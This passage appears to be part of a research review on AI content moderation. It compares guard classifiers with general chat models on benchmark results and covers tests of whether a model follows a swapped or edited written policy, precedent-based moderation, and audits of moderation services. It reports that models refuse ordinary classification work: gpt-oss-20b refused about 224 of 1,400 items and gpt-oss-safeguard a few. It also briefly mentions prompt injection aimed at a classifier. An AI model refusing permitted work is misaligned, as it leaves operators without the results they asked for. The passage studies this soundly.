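### General models with no guard training

Recent general models have largely caught up with guards on the usual benchmarks. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the guard it introduces with older guards and two general models on six test sets. Five are public, and the sixth is the paper's own and contains policies that AdaGuard was not trained on. The averages below cover all six.

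| Model | Guard training | Average F1 | F1 on XSTest | F1 on unseen policies | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | Yes | 90.5 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 8.1 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 90.3 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 3.9 s |
| AdaGuard (4 billion parameters) | Yes | 90.3 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 87.4 | 88.8 | 85.9 | 17.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | Yes | 82.0 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 s |
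| WildGuard | Yes | 78.7 | 93.2 | 77.5 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 74.6 | 88.8 | 73.7 | 0.8 s |

The top three averages are effectively tied. Gemma-4-26B did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, and took half as long. gpt-oss-safeguard's largest lead over Gemma was on SORRY-Bench, where a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Gemma was also slightly ahead of AdaGuard on the unseen policies, which should have favoured AdaGuard because the same synthetic process produced its training data. Setting gpt-oss-safeguard to reason more made it less accurate and much slower.

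Waibl and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 24 systems, including commercial chat models, on 1,100 harmful items, 100 of them hate speech, and 300 harmless ones. They gave every general model the same short instruction to answer 1 if "the following prompt" was harmful and 0 if not. The table shows half of the systems, with costs in US dollars for items processed one at a time.

| System | Type | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Hate speech flagged | Delay | Cost per million items |
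|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 85% | 0.19 s | 130 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 75% | 0.72 s | 64 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 91% | 0.43 s | 29 |
| WildGuard | Guard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 83% | 0.17 s | 110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1% | 0.9% | 82% | 1.42 s | 390 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 64% | 1.04 s | 490 |
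| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard | 89.0% | 0.0% | 71% | 0.51 s | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | 62% | not timed | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 70.4% | 2.0% | 42% | 0.29 s | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 60% | 0.68 s | 110 |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | 61.9% | 0.2% | 66% | 1.80 s | 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard | 18.3% | 0.0% | 3% | 0.03 s | 20 |

Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B is not statistically significant. Performance varies much more among guard models, and among general chat models, than between the best of each, so the choice of specific model matters more than its type.

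The prompt also affects how a general model ranks. In separate runs, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Some of the flags came from the providers' safety filters rather than from the chat models. Google's service blocked about 56 items per run, and Anthropic's blocked 54 of those sent to Sonnet. Waibl and colleagues counted every block as a "harmful" verdict.

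The guards were typically about five times as fast as the general models, partly because many of them ran locally and their timings exclude network delays. Among systems accessed over the internet, the guards were still about three times as fast. Cost depends more on how a platform runs the model. Processing many items at once cut Qwen3Guard's cost to about $4 per million, less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's, but a platform needs enough traffic to keep the machine busy.

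Developers of new guards sometimes report bigger leads. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports beating GPT-5 by 9.6% in F1 on chatbot replies. Wang and Li report that their guard beat the best version of Qwen3Guard by an average of 8 points over four sets of replies. But on one of those sets, their guard scored 95 and no other model exceeded 71, most likely because the guard's training data resembled that set. Without that set, its lead is about 2 points.

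Hu tested four guards on the items used for the six open chat models described earlier, leaving out a set of moral dilemmas. All four guards wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the chat models' average of 33%, but that average is easy to beat because it includes Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything under the original prompt. The guards' misses were more serious. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma-9B missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran for reference on the full set, missed 19% and wrongly flagged 10%.

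### Chatbot data and user posts

Most of these test sets contain requests to chatbots or chatbots' replies. Inan and colleagues distinguish guarding a chatbot from moderating what people post. They note that people's writing differs from a model's in style and length. They also say that harm in human content is typically limited to hate speech, but that is too narrow, since platforms also remove scams, threats and nudity. Still, guarding a chatbot and moderating posts need different rules.

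When someone expresses an intention to hurt themselves, Llama Guard's guidelines treat any reply without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This rule is sensible for a chatbot, but on a social network it would flag a friend who replied, "I love you, please call me." The guidelines also class statements that contain slurs as inappropriate and list no exception for quoting a slur to condemn it, although Meta's rules for its own platforms have one. The training data also leans toward chatbot use, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 89 about self-harm.

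Tests of guards on real social media posts are scarce. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, the items most like such posts are the 100 examples of hate speech, which are mostly statements, such as a claim that wheelchair users are faking their disability. Nearly every system in the table did worse on these than on harmful items in general. GPT-5.2 fell from 90% to 64% and Llama Guard 4 from 70% to 42%. The general models may have done worse because their instruction referred to a "prompt", which fits a request better than a statement. With only 100 items, small differences between systems could also be due to chance.

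The same results include a tool listed as "analyze-text", apparently Microsoft's content-safety service. In a single run, it flagged only 53% of the harmful items, ranking second from last among the 24 systems. It caught 7% of the requests about hacking but 90% of the hate speech, more than any guard in the table. A social network that chose its moderator by overall rank would have missed one of the best tools for hate speech.

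The false positive rates are even harder to apply to posts. The 300 harmless items are clear-cut everyday requests, and few resemble satire, reclaimed slurs or counter-speech. The sample is also small, so Qwen3Guard's zero false positives are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. If 1% of posts violated the policy, its precision could be anywhere from about 42% to 100%, even if posts were no harder to judge than these requests.

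Other tests suggest that models would not score around 90 on harder material. *GMP* (2026) tests models on content that breaks several rules at once and on rules that change. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the best models, but on one of its two tasks, Gemma-3-27B placed in the middle-to-high range with an average F1 of only 0.58. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guards in three specialised domains. At a 1% false positive rate, one version of Aegis-Guard, which Nvidia built from Llama Guard, caught 31% to 50% of harmful prompts, depending on the domain.

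### What guards inherit from chat models

A good guard classifier doesn't need to start from a model with refusal training. Meta built Llama Guard from a model without it, and Inan and colleagues warn that the guard might therefore give unethical replies if used as a chatbot. Llama Guard learned what counts as harmful from human labels. Without examples in the prompt, the original Llama 2 could not do the task because it produced only malformed output.

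Two later guards, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen, allow a rough comparison between starting from a foundation model and starting from a chat model. WildGuard started from Mistral-7B, which *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes as a foundation model, meaning one without chat training. PolyGuard-Qwen started from a chat model and was trained partly on translations of WildGuard's training data, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). In tests by Waibl and colleagues, WildGuard flagged 92.5% of harmful items and PolyGuard-Qwen 92.9%, and both wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. The underlying models differ in other ways, but a larger gap would be likely if refusal training helped guards greatly.

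Chat models can still influence a guard through its labels. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write many of WildGuard's harmless training prompts and to check the labels on synthetic examples, and they used OpenAI's moderation service to label prompts from real users. In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals, but only 82% of judgements about whether a reply was harmful. Some of the remaining 18% reflects disagreement among the human annotators, who agreed only moderately about harmful replies. The rest is GPT-4's mistakes, which WildGuard may have learned.

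This also complicates the finding that WildGuard matches GPT-4. The test items came from the same synthetic data as the training items, and the researchers used GPT-4 to decide which human labels to recheck. A guard that makes the same mistakes as GPT-4 could score higher on such a test than on labels people produced independently. Shared training and labels may also help explain why guards tend to catch the requests that chat models already refuse.

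Models can still refuse after guard training. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote a refusal instead of a label for about 8 of the 1,400 items in each of Waibl and colleagues' runs.

### What fine-tuning adds

gpt-oss-safeguard's eight refusals are far fewer than those of gpt-oss-20b, the general model of the same size and family, which refused about 224 of the 1,400 items in each run. Including cut-off and unreadable replies, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7% of items. Its 61.9% detection rate covers only the items it answered. Even if a platform treated every missing verdict as a flag, gpt-oss-20b would have caught at most about 71% of the harmful items, compared with 89% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Guard training therefore seems to have improved detection as well as reduced refusals.

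A detailed policy in the prompt may provide much of the same benefit. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues gave the models written policies, gpt-oss-20b was only 3 points behind gpt-oss-safeguard, and less than 1 point behind on unseen policies. The two studies used different items and measures, so the written policies are only one possible reason for the smaller gap.

Fine-tuning adds less accuracy to a capable chat model, which already has most of the skill, than to a weaker one. On unseen policies, AdaGuard's training raised F1 for individual policy verdicts from 75 to 80 for a small Gemma 4 model and from 27 to 65 for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-4B. Guard training on one policy also reduces the data needed to learn another. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

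A fixed output format makes it simple to set a threshold, because the label always appears in the same place. General models also allow this when they answer with one of two letters and the provider reveals the token probabilities. Qwen3Guard's output is longer and begins with "Safety:", but an operator could still read the probabilities where the label appears, and other researchers have measured the model's calibration. Wang and Li's argument that this format rules out an adjustable threshold therefore seems too strong. Guards that reason first are less convenient, because the software has to wait for the reasoning to finish.

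AdaGuard reduces that wait by deciding, for each policy, whether to reason before answering. It averaged 7.5 seconds per item this way, compared with 11.6 when it always reasoned, and was slightly more accurate. With reasoning switched off, it took 2.6 seconds, and its average F1 fell from 90.3 to 89.3. A platform with millions of posts to check might reasonably accept that loss and use the savings for human review.

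## Tests of whether a verdict follows the written policy

A classifier's verdicts can match a platform's policy on most posts even if it isn't following the policy, because most policies ban much of what chat models and guard classifiers already treat as harmful. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this, since they pair each post with one rule and one right answer. The decisive test is to change the rule but not the post, and check whether the verdict changes as the new rule requires.

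### One post under two policies

Suppose a gay man celebrates his fortieth birthday with a post in which he proudly calls himself the loudest gay man in the village, except that he uses a slur instead of "gay man". Policy A bans all slurs. Policy B bans them too, but lets people reclaim a slur for their own group. The post breaks Policy A, and Policy B allows it. A classifier that judges the post under both policies can give four pairs of verdicts:

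| Under Policy A | Under Policy B | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | Permitted | The classifier applied both rules correctly |
| Violating | Violating | It reacted to the slur and ignored the exception, or failed to recognise the use as reclaimed |
| Permitted | Permitted | It considered the post harmless and ignored the ban |
| Permitted | Violating | It misread the rules, or its verdict changed by chance |

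A classifier that flags every slur would get a perfect score on a test under Policy A alone, as would one that never flags them on a test under Policy B alone. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) report that GPT-4 rated a neutral remark about someone's jean shorts as toxic because it contained a racial slur, although human raters did not. GPT-4 was given only one definition of toxicity, so it is unclear whether an explicit exception would have changed its verdict.

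One correct pair could be luck, so researchers need many. If $v_i$ is the classifier's verdict on post $i$ and $y_i$ the right one, the share of posts with both verdicts right is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i(A)=y_i(A)]\cdot \mathbf{1}[v_i(B)=y_i(B)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When the right verdict differs between the policies for every post, a classifier that ignores the policy still gets half of its individual verdicts right, but its $S$ is zero. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give an $S$ of about 25%.

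### From GPT-4 to policy-as-prompt

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early procedure for moderating with a written policy. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said the procedure cut policy development from months to hours, and contrasted it with an approach that relies mainly on the model's "own internalized judgment" of what is safe. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found the technique less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones.

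Experts who edit a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them may be fitting the wording to a few examples and to one model. Agreement on posts they didn't use while editing is better evidence that GPT-4's verdicts follow the policy.

Reddit is well suited to this test because volunteers moderate each community under its own rules. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the description and rules of 95 communities and asked whether it would remove comments from each. They drew 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that moderators had left up. In the median community, GPT-3.5 was 63.7% accurate, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 39.8%. Its accuracy was highest on r/movies, at about 82%, but only 42% on r/AskHistorians, where moderators often need expert knowledge to judge an answer.

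These results probably understate what GPT-3.5 could do with the right rules. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers seem to have collected the rules years later, so GPT-3.5 may have applied rules that didn't exist when moderators made their decisions. The results also depended on the model version, with median recall of 63% for the March 2023 version and 40% for the June version on the same prompts and comments.

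The model judged each comment only against its own community's rules, so the study was not a swap test. It did show that a short list of rules was often not enough for a model to reproduce moderators' decisions.

### What a prompt leaves out

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the practice in *Policy-as-Prompt* and described how it differs from older methods. Traditionally, policy experts wrote guidelines for annotators, who tried them on hypothetical cases, discussed the ambiguous ones and labelled thousands of examples. Engineers then trained a classifier on the labels. A prompt removes the need for labelled examples, but those examples also conveyed much of the policy's meaning. If a few annotators misunderstood a rule, the many other labels could outweigh their mistakes. A prompt has to convey everything in its text, including what annotators would have learned from one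 another.

Some wording that suits people doesn't suit a classifier. For example, Meta's policy uses "may" for posts whose intention is unclear. Someone turning that policy into a prompt has to choose whether the model should flag such posts, permit them or refer them to a person, and that choice changes the policy. Length is another difficulty. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, 9,400 in X's and 26,300 in Meta's. Bluesky also doesn't publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so some of its rules aren't available.

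Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's verdicts, using 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. GPT-4o-mini assigned each request to one category, such as hate, self-harm or "not violating". It was most accurate when the policy had headings and bullet points, and least accurate when the policy was wordy. Its accuracy was 78.9% with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with a concise version, but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. OpenAI had presented GPT-4's sensitivity to small differences in wording as an advantage, because it lets a platform change its rules quickly. That sensitivity also means that a change to the punctuation alone can affect which posts the platform removes.

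### Swapping the policy

The closest match to the decisive test uses images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as family products, journalism and medical education. One policy allows nudity only in medical or educational images, and a stricter one bans it everywhere. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the right verdict is "unsafe" if any of them bans the image. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a program applied the rules to those facts to produce the right answers.

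Song and colleagues scored a pair of policies as correct only if the model got both verdicts right. They averaged the scores over images and risk categories:

| Model | Accuracy on single verdicts | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
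| Qwen3.5-35B, without reasoning | 60.2% | 18.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4 almost never got both verdicts right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so a score this low means the guard usually gave the same verdict under both policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below 25%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly used the policy but still failed on about half of the pairs. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

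Some failures may be errors in reading the image rather than in following the rules, since a model that misses a small licence plate can't apply a privacy rule to it. But people who judged a sample of the items were right 89% of the time, so most of the rules and images were clear enough for a careful reader. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to text, because nobody appears to have published a paired test of this size with social media posts.

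### Removing and reordering clauses

A smaller change is to delete only the policy clause that a text violates. The text then breaks no rule, so the right verdict becomes "safe". *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) applies this test to general models and to DynaGuard, a guard trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. It also shuffles the list of rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict.

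| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, reordered | Same verdict in every order | Verdict became "safe" after clause removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 75.6% | 72.8% | 80% | 64% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 66% | Not tested |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked it first. But it lost 7.4 points when the rules were reordered, and it kept flagging most of the texts after the rule against them was deleted. Qwen3-4B stopped flagging texts after the deletion much more often, especially when it reasoned before answering.

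Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them, but their comparison doesn't establish this. DynaGuard-8B also differs from Qwen3-4B in size, and they didn't test the same model before and after training. Qwen3-4B's flips are also less impressive than they look, because without reasoning its F1 score under the full policy was only 27 out of 100, so it often failed to apply the rules even when they were present.

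Deleting a clause can also affect texts that the clause doesn't cover. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) wrote a policy to stop programmers from pasting passwords and other confidential material into AI coding tools. The policy also covered prompt injection, meaning text that tries to manipulate the classifier. When they removed the definition of prompt injection, the share of harmful prompts that gpt-oss-safeguard stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points. Injection attempts made up about 28% of the harmful prompts in the full dataset. If the test set had a similar mix, the deletion must also have changed verdicts on leaks that the remaining rules banned.

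### Rules the model has not seen before

A platform that writes a new rule needs a classifier that can apply it without more training. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called DynaBench, which has 543 conversations between users and chatbots. They come with policies of up to 91 rules, none of which appears in the training set. Many of the rules concern business rather than harm, such as a ban on offering refunds or a limit of three sentences per reply. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13 out of 100, and the general model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew longer.

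In *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-Defined Policies*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) later ran more models on DynaBench. Their AdaGuard is unrelated to the guard of the same name that Kazemi Rad and colleagues built. Its training data included pairs of examples that differed only in the rules or only in the behaviour. They used the same process to make a test set, AdaptiveSafety, which contains records of AI agents using tools such as email.

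| Model | Accuracy on DynaBench | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 51.9% | 58.9% |

A program that never flagged a violation would score about 51% on DynaBench and 50% on AdaptiveSafety. Each purpose-built guard did much better on its own developers' test set. AdaGuard-4B scored more than 17 points lower on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, and DynaGuard-8B scored 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety than on DynaBench. GPT-5.2, which had no guard training, showed a smaller gap between the two. The test sets differ in the kind of material as well as the rules, so the drops don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar rules. But they suggest that a platform should be wary of a guard's score on its developer's own "unseen" policies.

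### One policy on four models

A platform may also want to move its policy from one model to another. Park and colleagues froze their policy, 106 lines of plain text with 12 worked examples, and gave it to four models along with 927 test prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
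| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% across four models, which leaves out Llama's result. The top scorer, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an advantage because it was the main classifier during development, when Park and colleagues revised the policy after studying errors on a validation set. The test prompts were new, which avoids part of the problem with OpenAI's procedure, but the policy's wording may still have suited the model used to develop it. A platform that changes models should therefore expect to retest its policy and perhaps rewrite it. Stopping leaks is also probably easier than judging insults, because it is easier to define a live password than contempt.

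### Bluesky's rules on Bluesky's posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether more detailed rules help on real social media posts. They gave several models four versions of Bluesky's policy: short definitions of each label, the definitions plus the principles behind them, the definitions plus detailed rules and exceptions, and all of these combined. Because the human moderators' instructions are secret, the detailed rules came from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

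Human reviewers considered 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the reviewers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the share that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts at a precision of 55%, and GPT-5.6 caught 58% at a precision of 31%. Only about 27 posts were unsafe, so small differences between models mean little.

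Each model gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of posts, whichever version of the policy it received. This does not necessarily mean the models ignored the written policy, because the versions describe the same rules and most posts are plainly harmless. Differences in detail between versions mattered for a small group of posts near the boundary.

Guard training made the models worse at this task. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44. The policy text still had some effect on Llama Guard 4's verdicts. It flagged 15% of posts from news outlets, universities and other verified organisations with its own list, and 4% with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, a guard trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, compared with 10% for its general counterpart.

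### Volunteer moderators

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a position paper without an experiment, consider how policy-as-prompt would affect communities that govern themselves. One of their arguments is that chat models give a developer's instructions priority over those of a customer or user, so a community that writes rules into a prompt is only adding to a set of instructions that other people control.

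They also argue that volunteer moderators learn what a community is like by applying its rules, and use that knowledge when they revise the rules. If a model takes over the daily decisions, the volunteers may lose the experience they need to notice when a rule has stopped working. They may also reword rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users can't evade it, which would leave members less able to question decisions. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist human moderators.

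These effects are plausible, but measuring them would require following real communities over time. The Reddit experiments give some support to both sides. On r/NSFW_GIF, where people share sexual images, 68% of GPT-3.5's errors were false positives, often because it flagged sexual content that the community wants. The cause could be either training or instructions that outrank the community's. On r/worldnews, however, reviewers agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48% of the comments it had supposedly flagged in error. For example, moderators had left up "Lol you're a fucking idiot" despite a rule against personal attacks. A model that only suggested removals could have caught such comments for busy volunteers and left the decision to them.

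### Making the model cite a clause

If a model has to name the broken rule, reviewers can check its choice. Li and colleagues' guard, LPG, identifies the user's intent, picks out the relevant clauses, and gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". To save time, it does most of this reasoning in its internal states rather than in words. LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B did when writing out its reasoning. LPG was also trained on 40,000 examples with constantly changing lists of rules, so citing clauses may account for only part of its accuracy.

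Citations can reveal when a correct verdict rests on the wrong rule. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 76% of the time but identified exactly the right set of violated rules only 53% of the time, so users appealing some of the correct verdicts would have received a wrong or incomplete explanation. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules, though some of the rest may not have applied to those posts. A citation does not prove that the clause caused the verdict, because a model can choose a verdict first and find a clause afterwards. Deleting the cited clause and running the post again would be a better check.

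Longer reasoning helps some models more than others. In Song and colleagues' image test, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's paired score from 19% to 30%, but the average verdict took 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second. Among models trained for the task, those that answered in a few words did better than those that learned to reason first.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B gained most from a first round of fine-tuning, on images paired with policies in varying order, which raised its average F1 from 21 to 73. A second round, on matched pairs, raised it to 77. The second round also raised the share of pairs with both verdicts right from 58% to 70% on unfamiliar policies, but lowered it from 83% to 74% on familiar ones. In this round, Song and colleagues showed the model the same image under a policy that bans it, $q^+$, and one that allows it, $q^-$. If $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe", the training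 penalises it by

$$L_{pair} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(q^+) - s(q^-)\,]\big)$$

The penalty is zero only when the score under the ban exceeds the score under the permission by at least a margin $m$. A model that uses only the image gives both prompts the same score and always receives the full penalty. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same pairs without this penalty, its average F1 fell from 77 to 59. On policies held out of training, Gemini 3 Flash was still more accurate than the trained guard on single verdicts (78% versus 70%).

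### Worked examples and precedents

A platform can also show the model past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with ten typical posts for each label and ten safe ones. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with these examples as with the full written policy (F1 of 0.59 versus 0.60). Gemma 4 caught 92% of unsafe posts instead of 67%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. The models had to process the examples again with every post, so Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long and GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much.

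Using the most similar past violations as examples for each new post made the results worse, because the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". A likely reason is that almost every example resembling the new post was a violation, while the safe examples came from a fixed set of posts by organisations.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) avoids this problem by including safe posts among the precedents. Its system, tested on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote), doesn't show the policy to a model. Instead, a model summarises each new post and keeps its most telling phrases, and software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has a label and a minimum similarity, and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that minimum. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies.

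Suppose ten cases qualify, six labelled "safe" and four "high risk", so the majority vote labels the post safe. The platform then tightens its policy, and experts relabel three of the safe cases as high risk. The vote becomes seven to three for "high risk", without anyone retraining a model or rewriting a prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. After the change, the system's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%, about what one would expect from a classifier that kept applying the old labels.

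The comparison favors the precedents because the library received the new labels. If the altered labels were spread evenly, experts first had to apply the new policy to about 8,000 cases in the library. The system follows those experts rather than the written rules, so its verdicts would repeat any misreading of the policy. Precedents still suit a platform whose rules are hard to put into words, and they let a reviewer see exactly which past decisions led to a removal.

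### Ideas of harm and vague rules

Vague wording can't explain the failures on plain rules. On DynaBench, Qwen3Guard-8B caught only 6 of 267 violations and never wrongly flagged a compliant conversation. Although the policy was in its prompt, it still checked for the harms it had learned in training, which don't include offering a refund or writing a fourth sentence. Learned harm categories are also the best explanation for Llama Guard 4's nearly fixed verdicts on images, and perhaps for DynaGuard's flags on texts after the relevant rule was removed. These categories don't always make a model stricter, because a guard with a narrow list of harms permits whatever the list omits.

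Vague rules matter more for insults and other matters of degree. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 often disagreed over whether a Bluesky post was rude or acceptable, and Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen cited the exceptions. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time, so it is hard to say that either model misapplied the rule.

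Other errors have neither cause. The r/worldnews rules clearly banned personal attacks, but these made up about half of the violations that GPT-3.5 missed there. Some were as plain as calling another user a moron. Missing context caused mistakes too. When Kumar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the comment a user was replying to, it corrected 35% of its errors. They retried only comments it had got wrong, so they couldn't see whether the extra context also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

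For guards with a fixed list of harms, built-in ideas of harm are probably the main problem. For strong general models, the main problem depends on the rule. The image tests suggest that these models often fail to follow even explicit exceptions, while on rudeness the problem is often the policy itself. Refusal training may contribute to the built-in ideas, but nobody appears to have run a policy swap on copies of one model with and without that training.

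A platform can tell which problem it has by asking trained reviewers to judge the same posts under both versions of a rule. If the reviewers disagree, the rule needs rewriting. If they agree and the model doesn't change its verdict, clearer wording probably won't be enough, and the platform would do better to try another model or train one on matched pairs.

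## Audits of moderation services and platforms

Platforms rarely disclose which models are used to moderate their users' posts, so outsiders can't run the tests described so far on those models. Outsiders can instead send the same text to publicly available moderation services, and audits of this kind have shown large differences between services. They can also study what platforms publish about their own mistakes, but this is much less informative because platforms mostly publish totals.

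### One sentence, seven systems

The largest comparison is *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025). It tested four chat models, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective on more than 1.3 million English sentences assembled from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most also end with a call to shun or harm the group. The prompt for the chat models did not define hate speech, because Fasching and Lelkes wanted to measure each model's built-in standard for it.

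On a scale from 0 to 1, the hateful sentences scored an average of 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service, 0.57 with GPT-4o and 0.51 with Perspective. The systems' scores were closest for sentences with severe slurs. The standard deviation between the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The table shows average scores for two groups on which the systems disagreed.

| System | Type | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
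|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | Guard classifier | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | Chat model | 0.74 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chat model | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat model | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | Toxicity classifier | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Guard classifier | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as the same attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's scored them almost equally. Many platforms would want the higher score for attacks on Christians, since religion is a protected characteristic under rules such as Meta's and political attitude usually isn't. Some of the disagreement between systems therefore probably arises because developers chose different rules, without asking the platforms that use their products.

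Fasching and Lelkes treat a wide spread of scores within one system as inconsistency. By that measure, OpenAI's moderation service was the least consistent and Mistral's the most, largely because Mistral's gave nearly every sentence a score close to 1. But a good classifier should give the test sentences different scores, because they range from a mild generalisation about "some" members of a group to a call for violence against "all" of them.

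Differences in scores can also exaggerate differences in verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each system switches from "not hate" to "hate". Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 mostly switched between 0.4 and 0.6, while GPT-4o and Claude switched at lower scores, and at almost zero for some slurs. Mistral Large gives higher scores than GPT-4o but also has a higher switching point, so the two would disagree about fewer posts than their average scores suggest. Each chat model's switching point also varied from group to group, so a platform that set one threshold for a model's scores would in effect apply a different standard to each group.

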